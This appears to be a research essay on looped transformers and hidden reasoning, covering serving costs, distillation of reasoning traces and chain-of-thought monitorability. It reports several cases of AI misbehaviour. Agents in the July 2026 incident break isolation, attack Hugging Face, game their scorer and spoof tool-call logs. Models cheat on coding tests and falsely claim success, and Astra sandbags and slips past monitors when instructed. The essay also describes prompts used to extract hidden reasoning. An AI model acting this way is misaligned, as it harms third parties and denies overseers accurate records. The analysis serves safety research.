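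Sharing reduced that model's total memory use from 63.8 to 21.6 GB in one test. Prairie and colleagues also simulated heavy traffic on larger models, which they made by looping the middle third of existing ones. At two requests per second, throughput rose by 23.6%, and the time within which 90% of users received their first token fell from 139 to 23 seconds. At half a request per second, sharing made no difference. Sharing saves storage, but each loop must still read the shared cache.

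Koi and Dory, which were also trained with varying numbers of loops, needed no extra training to share the last loop's cache. With four loops, sharing changed Koi's scores by −3.0 to +2.3 points and Dory's by −2.1 to +0.4. In both models, the cache stayed the same size as with one loop.

In another design, later loops share the first loop's cache. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025) introduced this design. *LoopCoder-v2* uses it, with each later loop also keeping its own results for the latest 64 tokens in a small private cache. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a formula for the size of such a cache. For four loops and 10,000 tokens, each layer stores 10,192 entries instead of 40,000.

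Sharing the last loop's cache may also let hidden reasoning run from token to token, which raises opaque serial depth. Sharing the first loop's cache doesn't allow this, because information still moves only from earlier loops to later ones. But a model has to be trained for first-loop sharing. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro without that training, the model's GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 18.7%. Last-loop sharing can work without retraining, as a late change to the serving software, so a company trying to save memory could give a level 1 model the capacity for long opaque recurrence (level 2).

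### Variable loops and software built for a fixed path

A model could save computation by running fewer loops on easy tokens, but this disrupts batching, because standard serving software is designed for every token to take the same path. If one token needs two loops and another needs four, the software must either hold the first until the second finishes or split the batch.

Schwethelm and colleagues built a scheduler that forms a new batch after every loop, so another user's token can take the place of one that exits. Exit decisions are normally available only when a loop ends, and the chip would stand idle while the scheduler assembled the next batch. The researchers therefore had the model make each decision one loop early. Compared with running every loop for every token, throughput rose by a factor of 1.32 to 1.53 on Ouro and 1.30 to 1.37 on Huginn. They tested on a single chip and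 didn't try mixture-of-experts models. A developer can also avoid the scheduling problem by fixing the number of loops for each request, as Ladhak and colleagues do.

Existing software also runs looped models inefficiently in other ways. Lu and colleagues found that the chip ran 5,689 small programs to produce one Ouro token, because each loop repeated every minor operation. For Huginn, the software reserved cache space for 256 combinations of layer and loop, but the model never used 124 of them. After they fixed these and other problems, Ouro ran 1.65 to 2.15 times as fast and Huginn 1.77 to 3.16 times as fast on short prompts.

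These gains are measured against looped models running on poor software, so they reduce the extra cost of looping but don't make a looped model cheaper to run than an ordinary one. They do suggest that the software obstacle is temporary, since university researchers removed much of it and a frontier developer could spread the cost of the same engineering work over far more users.

### Price, speed and shorter text

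Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models, and describes looping as a way to use less computing power per prompt. The article gives no figures for what businesses spend, and their complaints are a reason to adopt any method of cutting costs, not just looping. By the break-even rule, looping cuts costs only if it shortens the text enough or lets a smaller model replace a larger one.

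Charging by the token can make the saving look bigger than it is. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, Koi's average attempt at Terminal-Bench would cost a customer $2.16 with one loop and $1.08 with four. But the developer's chips would be busy for about as long in both cases. To earn the same revenue per attempt, the developer would have to double the price per token, and the customer would save nothing, though they would still benefit from the higher success rate.

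Speed could be a stronger reason to adopt looping. The parallel loop transformer runs a later loop on one token at the same time as an earlier loop on the next, so producing a token takes little longer than a single pass. Suppose a model with half its layers looped four times shortens a 10,000-token CoT to 5,000. It would use 25% more computation, but the user could wait about half as long. This works best when the chip has idle computing units, as with small batches. A company that charges more for fast replies might accept the extra computation.

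Developers of serving software already give up some throughput for faster responses. In a test with 64 agent sessions, Lu and colleagues accepted 12% lower throughput to cut the median wait for the first token from 0.94 to 0.25 seconds, and made this the default setting. Looping by itself makes that wait longer, and four loops multiplied it by 2.33 in a model with the same layout as Koi.

A cheaper way to save tokens is to train an ordinary model to write less. In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a small penalty for length:

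reward = score for the answer − λ × number of tokens written

The constant λ sets the penalty for each token. A well-chosen λ leads the model to drop repetition and unnecessary checks, but if λ is too high, the model skips steps it needs and makes more mistakes. The penalty requires no new architecture, cache or serving software, and the cost per token stays the same.

If looping half the layers four times cut a 10,000-token CoT to 3,000 tokens, it would use as much computation as 7,500 ordinary tokens. A length penalty that trained an unlooped model to write 25% less would save just as much. The two methods can be combined, but shortening the text first makes looping harder to justify. Once an ordinary model needs only 5,000 tokens, the looped version must use fewer than 2,000 to save computation. A length penalty leaves opaque serial depth almost unchanged, but it may reduce monitorability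 by removing words that a monitor needs.

This alternative competes most directly with level 1. The full-bandwidth transformer (level 2) adds less than 1% to the computation per token and doesn't need a separate cache for each loop, so shortening the CoT by about 1% would offset the extra computation in service. On serving costs alone, it is therefore preferable to bounded looping, if the shorter reasoning seen in models with 1 billion parameters persists after later training. In a model that replaces its CoT with continuous thoughts (level 3), each thought takes about as much computation as a token, so the model saves computation only if it needs fewer thoughts than tokens. Coconut needed fewer on short maths problems, but with lower accuracy.

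## Evidence from use: what readable reasoning is worth to a developer

A written CoT helps a model reach an answer, and the developer can also train other models on it and search it for mistakes and misconduct. A model that reasoned in hidden states would have to be enough better or cheaper to make up for losing these uses. But rivals can also train on readable reasoning, so a developer has a commercial reason to reveal less of it.

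### Training data that any model can use

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. To distil reasoning, a developer gives the teacher a large set of problems and samples several attempts at each. It keeps the attempts that end in a correct answer and trains the student to reproduce them, CoT included. The student minimises the same error as in pretraining:

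loss = −Σ log(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

Reinforcement learning typically gives a model one score for a whole attempt, while a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens gives a student model 10,000 training targets. The student also gets a working line of reasoning from the start, so it doesn't have to find one by trial and error.

The best-known case dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six distilled models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems. It kept only correct attempts at these problems and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared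 with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

R1 and its students had different vocabularies, numbers of layers and hidden-state sizes. This didn't matter, because each student could split the text into its own tokens. Hidden states don't carry over so easily, since their numbers mean something only to the weights that read them. Suppose a layer multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix of weights W. For any rotation R:

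W × h = (W × R⁻¹) × (R × h)

A second model could store R × h wherever the first stores h and, with its weights adjusted to match, compute exactly the same result. Two equally able models can therefore use unrelated coordinates, and further training can shift a single model's coordinates. A developer could train a translator between two of its models, but small errors might build up over a long hidden chain. The developer could also distil only the final answers, but the student model would then have to learn the reasoning on its own.

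Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says frontier developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks. Some students learned from a teacher's exact reasoning and others from high-level summaries of it. After this training and a little reinforcement learning, the students trained on the exact traces did better. OpenAI presented the result as a reason to keep traces from outsiders, but it is equally a reason for the company to keep producing them for its own use.

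Replacing the CoT (level 3) would end the supply of new traces. With bounded looping (level 1), the model still writes its reasoning, but if the loops shorten the text, a student model without loops may be unable to follow the larger jumps between steps. Long opaque recurrence (level 2) could leave bigger gaps, because the model might carry important results forward in its hidden states without ever writing them down.

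### Editing the reasoning and teaching rules

Developers can also change a written trace before they train on it. A reader's comment under *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* suggests having a model reread its own CoT, insert a remark, such as a note that it has made a mistake or a list of other possibilities, and continue from the edited text. The developer would train on the new version only if the result improved. The essay's author replied that models with hidden reasoning might eventually learn to examine their own thinking too, but that this could be much harder to develop. The proposal is untested, though developers already do a simpler version of this whenever they filter traces.

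OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which the company introduced in December 2024, uses written reasoning to teach safety rules. It works in four steps:

1. The developer puts the text of the relevant rules into the prompt with a user's request, and a model writes a CoT that applies the rules, followed by an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
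3. The developer deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the answers further. The grader doesn't see the CoT at this stage, because rewarding its content could teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

The second and third steps need reasoning that a grader can read and a training example can include. If the reasoning were hidden, a developer could still reward answers that follow the rules, but it could not directly show the model how to apply them in a difficult case. OpenAI has been extending this kind of training. After some of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the material it is adding to pretraining includes training on safety reasoning.

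A developer could teach the rules in text first and then move the reasoning into vectors, much as Coconut replaced written steps one stage at a time. But the developer would have to check that the model still applied the rules afterwards, and could do so only by observing its behaviour or interpreting the vectors.

### Why developers hide the text

A reasoning trace that helps a developer train a student model can also help a competitor. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation shortly after the release of R1. In February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of continuing to distil American models and of using new methods to get round OpenAI's defences. In written testimony to the committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve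 R1. "External data" could mean many things, so this is weaker evidence than the account records that Anthropic published in February.

Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It based the attribution on IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff.

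| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use and, later, Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Google reported in February 2026 that one campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. One instruction was to write its thinking in the same language as the user's question. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes a similar operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced reasoning it was supposed to keep private, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

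Developers have responded by hiding more of their models' reasoning and guarding it better. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes a combination of model training, filters, detection and enforcement. One filter, O'Shei explains, looks for leaked reasoning in the instructions that a model sends to outside tools. Another defence deletes the reasoning that followed a message when a user goes back and edits that message, so the user can't then ask the model to unpack it. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of attacks that extracted reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%.

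### Would latent reasoning protect a model better?

At level 3, there would be no written trace to steal. How much protection this adds depends on how many traces still leak when a developer hides the model's text. If an attacker sent 100,000 prompts, as in the Google case, a success rate of 54.0% would yield 54,000 traces and a rate of 0.2% would yield 200. DeepSeek used several hundred thousand reasoning examples to train R1's student models. Going from 200 traces to none would therefore add little protection compared with what better filters have already achieved.

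This comparison makes the filters look somewhat better than they are. Attackers change their methods when old ones stop working, so OpenAI will have to keep repairing its defences, whereas a trace that was never written can't leak. But much of the harvesting doesn't depend on the private CoT. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which a model with hidden reasoning could also do. MiniMax, which accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic found, wanted code and tool use. A model has to show these to be useful, whatever its architecture. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

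Hiding a CoT from customers may lose a company some goodwill. O'Shei objects that customers pay for those tokens and need them to notice when a long automated task is going wrong. Latent reasoning would also hide the working from the company's own staff. On present evidence, protection against copying is a good reason to hide a CoT but not to stop writing one.

Distillation could become a better reason to adopt latent reasoning if developers learned to pass hidden reasoning between their own models. A company with access to both models' weights could then distil its hidden chains, while a rival that saw only the answers could not. This would remove much of the training cost of level 3 and give the company an advantage that text reasoning can't provide. The reason is weaker for companies that publish their weights, as DeepSeek does, because anyone can run those models and record their hidden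 states.

### What a monitor gains from the text

Written reasoning is useful in everyday engineering. *13 Arguments* points out that developers and customers can use it to improve a prompt or find out why a model isn't following an instruction, and that developers can use it to build better misuse detectors. These benefits are hard to quantify, but OpenAI has measured how much better a monitor can judge a model's behaviour when it sees the CoT, which is a related benefit.

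In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave monitoring models three views of the same work. One monitor saw only the CoT, another saw only actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), and a third saw everything. The action-only view was meant to show how much ability to monitor would remain if developers lost the CoT altogether, for example by moving to neuralese. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports 13 evaluations made up of 24 test environments.

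The researchers scored each monitor with a simple product:

score = (share of real cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so differences in that rate don't distort comparisons between models.

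Some of the tests change one detail of a task and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Suppose a model picks one of four options 25% of the time without a hint, and 85% of the time when the prompt contains a hint favouring it. We can't tell which individual answers the hint caused, but it must account for at least (85 − 25) / 85, or about 71%, of the times the model picked that option after seeing the hint. A monitor gets full marks for detection if it identifies the hint's influence in at least that share of those answers.

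Other tests use mathematics and physics problems for which experts have listed every known route to the solution. The monitor has to find evidence that the model took one of them. The last group covers misconduct that the outcome reveals. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated. In one such case, a model wrote in its CoT that altering the clock used by the test was arguably cheating. In another, the model simply cheated and told the user that it had fixed the problem.

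Monitors that were given only the model's actions did poorly overall. Those given only the CoT did much better, and those given everything generally did best. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer also helped more if it had access to the CoT, which matters to a developer that wants to use cheap, trusted models to check stronger ones.

The CoT doesn't always reveal misbehavior, however. In tasks where the tools didn't work, some models falsely reported success with no sign of the deception in their CoT, probably because such a simple lie requires no planning. Monitors also did badly at detecting when a model had changed its moral judgment of a story to please the user. The action-only view is also an imperfect substitute for a level 3 model, because the models in the study reasoned in text, and one that had learned to reason in vectors might leave more or fewer clues in its actions. A developer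 could also give monitors access to the model's internal activity, which the study didn't test.

For level 1, the most relevant finding is that longer CoTs were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining computation and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but it used more computation at inference. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax" and suggests that developers may have to accept it in high-stakes uses. Looping has the opposite aim, adding computation to each token in the hope of writing fewer of them. The study included no looped models, so it can't show how much a second loop would reduce monitorability.

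Questioning a model afterwards would only partly make up for the loss of readable reasoning, because a level 3 model could give a monitor only its reply. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had done anything suspicious, monitors improved most if they could read the CoT behind the reply. The reply alone helped less, since the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

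### Reading the reasoning after the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack was a practical test of how useful readable reasoning is to developers. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through a specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with complete CoTs.

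They used these to work out why the agents had attacked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had written about getting access to, or information about, the program that scored their work. Eighty-nine had written about finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 about helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%. From the commands alone, the attack could easily have looked like an attempt to steal the answers, because the agents would have broken into private datasets for either purpose.

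The CoT also explained behaviour that would otherwise have made little sense. The agents had found a way to calculate the codes that proved success, yet hundreds of them spent days trying to make it look as if they had obtained the codes properly, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. No such check existed, and they could have passed by submitting the codes. A developer that knows this can correct the false belief or remove the impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. Without the CoT, the investigators could still have learned much of this from the agents' messages to one another, but those messages wouldn't have shown what agents considered and decided against. Wijk and colleagues could tell from the CoTs that a handful of agents had thought about alerting humans, though none had tried to.

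Records of actions also had a weakness, because the agents learned to falsify tool calls. The transcript showed one command and result while the computer did something else. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small and obvious trials. OpenAI reported that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. Even if those logs were sound, the trials show that a monitor that sees only actions depends on a record that capable agents may be able to change. The agents showed little interest in manipulating their CoTs, although a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen the CoTs too.

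The method has limits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the agents' view of events and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Some passages were also so cryptic that the investigators couldn't tell what they meant. The CoTs contained very little about deceiving humans, but this doesn't prove that the agents had no such aim.

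OpenAI used the same kind of evidence to trace the problem back to training. Its researchers searched the CoTs, actions and outputs of millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Finding these loopholes helps a developer even apart from safety, because a model that earns rewards by cheating isn't learning the skill the task was meant to teach.

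OpenAI did not need reasoning text for part of the diagnosis. It found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The evidence on prevention is also mixed. OpenAI believes that its current CoT monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it found that its "auto-review" system, which checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Both tests were done with hindsight, and neither shows that only a CoT monitor could have stopped the attack. At the time, OpenAI's CoT monitoring focused on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research runs like these.

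The investigation also showed that a company can share its models' reasoning selectively. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read the raw CoTs but, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI could therefore protect its traces from rivals and still submit them to outside scrutiny. If the model had been level 3, OpenAI would have had no readable reasoning to share.

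OpenAI now aims to extend CoT monitoring to every workload in which a model can use tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign, and the most severe alerts will page someone at any hour. The more a developer relies on such a system, the more it would lose by replacing the CoT, regardless of any promise to keep reasoning readable. Bounded looping would leave the system in place, though the monitors might have less text to read. At level 2 the monitors would also keep running, but a plan could develop along the hidden path without appearing in the text they read.

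## The deployed case: looped layers in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the only frontier model reported to use looped layers. It is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the loops caused this matters to other developers because it determines how much readable reasoning they would give up by adopting bounded looping (level 1).

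### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, the news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. Hashim writes that the claim came from an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the method to the one Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn, and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

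Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on social media a few hours later. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and said the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

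OpenAI's response makes the report fairly secure, although a single anonymous source would normally be weak evidence. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the coverage, saying that OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped architecture. They would have had little reason to say this if the model had no loops. Pachocki also promised to share more about Astra's design, but three months later outsiders were still relying on the original story. On 5 December, the pseudonymous blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) called Astra "reportedly" a looped transformer.

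### How many loops would fit

Pachocki's statement sets an upper limit:

layers used once + (layers in the loop × number of loops) ≤ 2 × GPT-4's layers

*How concerned should we be* guesses that Astra has three or four loops. It also predicts that a looped model would have fewer distinct layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. The table applies the limit to a few possible designs.

| Astra's distinct layers | Share inside the loop | Most loops allowed |
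|---|---|---|
| As many as GPT-4 | All | 2 |
| As many as GPT-4 | Half | 3 |
| Half as many | All | 4 |
| Half as many | Half | 7 |

Kahn says the looping covers only a portion of the architecture, which would leave room for more loops. But OpenAI may have stayed below the limit, since "within a factor of two" also covers a model no deeper than GPT-4. Two loops would fit every row, and two was the best number in several of the published controlled experiments. Three to four loops is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured the number.

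Any of these designs would be bounded looping. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it were 100, Astra would apply at most 200 layers to each token. At five heavy operations per layer, that is at most 1,000 operations per token, a tenth of the stricter limit for neuralese. Astra still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems.

A shared cache would avoid this limit, but Pachocki's wording seems to exclude one. He referred to the depth of the whole "computation graph", and on a long text a path through the cache could make that graph thousands of times deeper than GPT-4's. If he meant only the depth of a single pass, a shared cache would still be possible. However, three other OpenAI researchers made similar statements, and the comparison with Huginn also suggests a model that loops separately on each token.

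The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that limits of this kind offer much protection. Specialists in circuit complexity told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low, and he calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". This criticism applies to ordinary models too, since a 94-layer transformer is already close to that range. It is a reason to test what models of any architecture can do without writing out their reasoning.

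### Whether OpenAI could turn up the loops

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different concern, that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a model whose number of loops is low for now but easy to raise. A developer cannot add layers to an ordinary model after training, but it might be able to run a looped model for more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. If Astra now runs a 50-layer stack four times, it would have to run it 40 times to reach 10,000 heavy operations per token.

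Published models suggest that this works only if the developer prepares for it. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops and can use 64, but Ouro got worse beyond the four it was trained with. *How concerned should we be* also notes that loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to two in the 20-billion-parameter Loopie. If that pattern holds at OpenAI's scale, adding loops would bring little benefit. Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether Astra could run at much greater depth and perform correspondingly better, and whether its design makes depth unusually easy to increase in a future training run. The answers would show how close Astra is to long opaque recurrence (level 2).

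OpenAI probably loops layers for a more modest reason, to get better performance from the same amount of memory. One commentator quoted in the same essay applied a published estimate that running a block twice is equivalent to having about 1.38 times the parameters. By that estimate, a hypothetical looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion.

### Signs of looping at other developers

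A commenter under the essay recalled speculation from April and May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a looped transformer. It was based on a jump in the model's score on GraphWalks BFS, a test of tracing paths through a network. The theory of network connectivity predicts that looping should help with that kind of task, but better training or a longer CoT should help too. The commenter asked whether anyone had confirmed or refuted the idea and got no answer.

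*The Information* followed its report with *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, and listed Google DeepMind among the article's topics. The headline suggests that interest is spreading, but "reasoning strategies" could mean many things besides loops, and internal experiments would not count as adoption until a company deployed the result. The evidence about looping in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's later model, is indirect and comes from how well the model performs without written reasoning.

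### What OpenAI found about Astra's monitorability

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, lists lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol among its main findings. Astra's CoT is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

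These results mostly concern what Astra can do when instructed, which may differ from what it does without instruction. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside text about something else, so the risk may be confined to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. But a model could use its CoT to write down innocent-looking facts or intermediate results that it needs for a harmful plan it never states, so the risk may be broader than this finding suggests.

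Astra could control its reasoning much more than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking could. OpenAI measures controllability by telling a model to reason under a restriction, such as leaving out certain content, and checking whether it complies. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Low scores are reassuring because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either.

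Astra also tends to write less. On a test of turning recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks, it succeeded far more often than Sol with far fewer output tokens. Guan and colleagues had found that shorter CoTs are generally harder to monitor, so a model that writes less could be harder to monitor even if it has no tendency to conceal anything. Looping could add to this problem by shortening CoTs, since models such as Koi wrote fewer tokens with more loops.

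The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release and contributed a review to the system card. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the Institute found Astra's reasoning more opaque than that of earlier models. As part of its response to this greater opacity, OpenAI now runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitors read Astra's actions as well as its CoT, so they do not depend entirely on the CoT.

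### How much Astra can do without writing

The clearest way to look for an effect of looping is to test what a model can do without writing any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. The work was a collaboration between Redwood Research, Aether and two fellowship programmes.

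For each question, the researchers estimated how long a person would take with a calculator, paper and pencil. They used recorded times where they existed, ran small trials for some of the other benchmarks, and otherwise relied on estimates by an AI model. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, k sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer, and h is the no-CoT time horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5, h was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days).

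Ward and colleagues checked this against a second measure of difficulty, the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5's horizon on that scale was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon had doubled every 437 days. By contrast, METR had found that the length of software tasks models could complete with a CoT doubled about every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then had come from written reasoning.

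Ward and colleagues expected the no-CoT trend to reach horizons of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra seems to have passed seven minutes within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the original benchmarks, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Researchers can only locate the point where success drops to half if the model fails some hard questions, and these benchmarks contained too few. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers handle the missing hard questions.

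| Estimate for Astra | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 31 short-answer benchmarks, taken as they are | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours on which Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
| Short-answer benchmarks on which Astra's performance still varies | 9 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, mathematics only, September 2026 | About 30 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, competition mathematics, December 2026 | About 40 minutes |

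The researchers settled on a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and a possible range of eight minutes to an hour. Adding imaginary failures seems reasonable, because few people would expect Astra to solve a 32-hour problem without any written working, and it already does badly on some puzzles that take people only minutes. The Institute cautioned in the system card that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the September figure, and that the Institute had had little time for testing.

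Even the low end of the range is ahead of the earlier trend. At one doubling every 373 days, going from three minutes to eight would take about 17 months, and going from three to 30 would take about three years and five months. Ward and colleagues' data ended in April 2026, five months before Astra's release, and the trend would have added about one minute in that time.

However, the horizons alone do not prove that there was a jump, because the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 ran from under a minute to 62 minutes. The scores on identical tasks are better evidence. Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, by an average of 19.5 percentage points. The researchers used a new prompt that made it easier to get answers without reasoning, but they doubt that this affected the comparison much.

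In that fit, Astra's success rate falls slowly, from 80% on questions that take people a minute and a half to 50% at 19 minutes and about 34% at an hour. A 19-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that Astra can reliably do 19 minutes of work without writing out its reasoning. An agent carrying out a long hidden plan would need to get many such steps right in a row. But it could make short hidden decisions repeatedly during a long task, and Ward and colleagues think even three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test.

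### Whether looping explains the jump

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) attributes the decline in monitorability to three causes other than architecture. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure away from the private reasoning. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without any written reasoning.

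The controllability scores give this account some support. Control over the CoT rose about ninefold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, which is not known to be looped, and then almost fourfold from Sol to Astra. It is also hard to see why running layers twice would by itself teach a model to follow instructions about its reasoning. Spare hidden computation might make following them easier, because the model could work on the problem while using the text for something else, but nobody has shown that this happens in Astra.

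Outside critics reply that Astra's general improvement is too small to explain such a large drop. They note that the no-CoT results rose much faster than the trend and that no one seems to have forecast the decline. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their CoT increased with size but fell quickly with more post-training, yet Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning. Something therefore changed, but the cause might have been the training data or accidental pressure on the CoT rather than the loops.

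The size of Astra's general improvement is hard to judge. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, where Sol had scored 7.8%. On an index of programming tasks by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, Astra was ahead of other models, but not by much. The decline in monitorability could look like an ordinary result of progress when compared with the ARC-AGI-3 gain, but far too large for that when compared with the lead in programming. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, is sceptical of the link to looping and asks "how (or rather, if)" the technique relates to hidden reasoning.

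Astra's results by task offer a partial test of whether looping caused its jump in performance. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, looping helped small models carry out several steps in a row but did not help them store more facts. If looping was responsible, Astra should have improved most on tasks that need many steps and least on tasks that need knowledge.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
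|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind a visual pattern) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of references) | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| British A-level exams, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Crossword clues | 14% | 24% |
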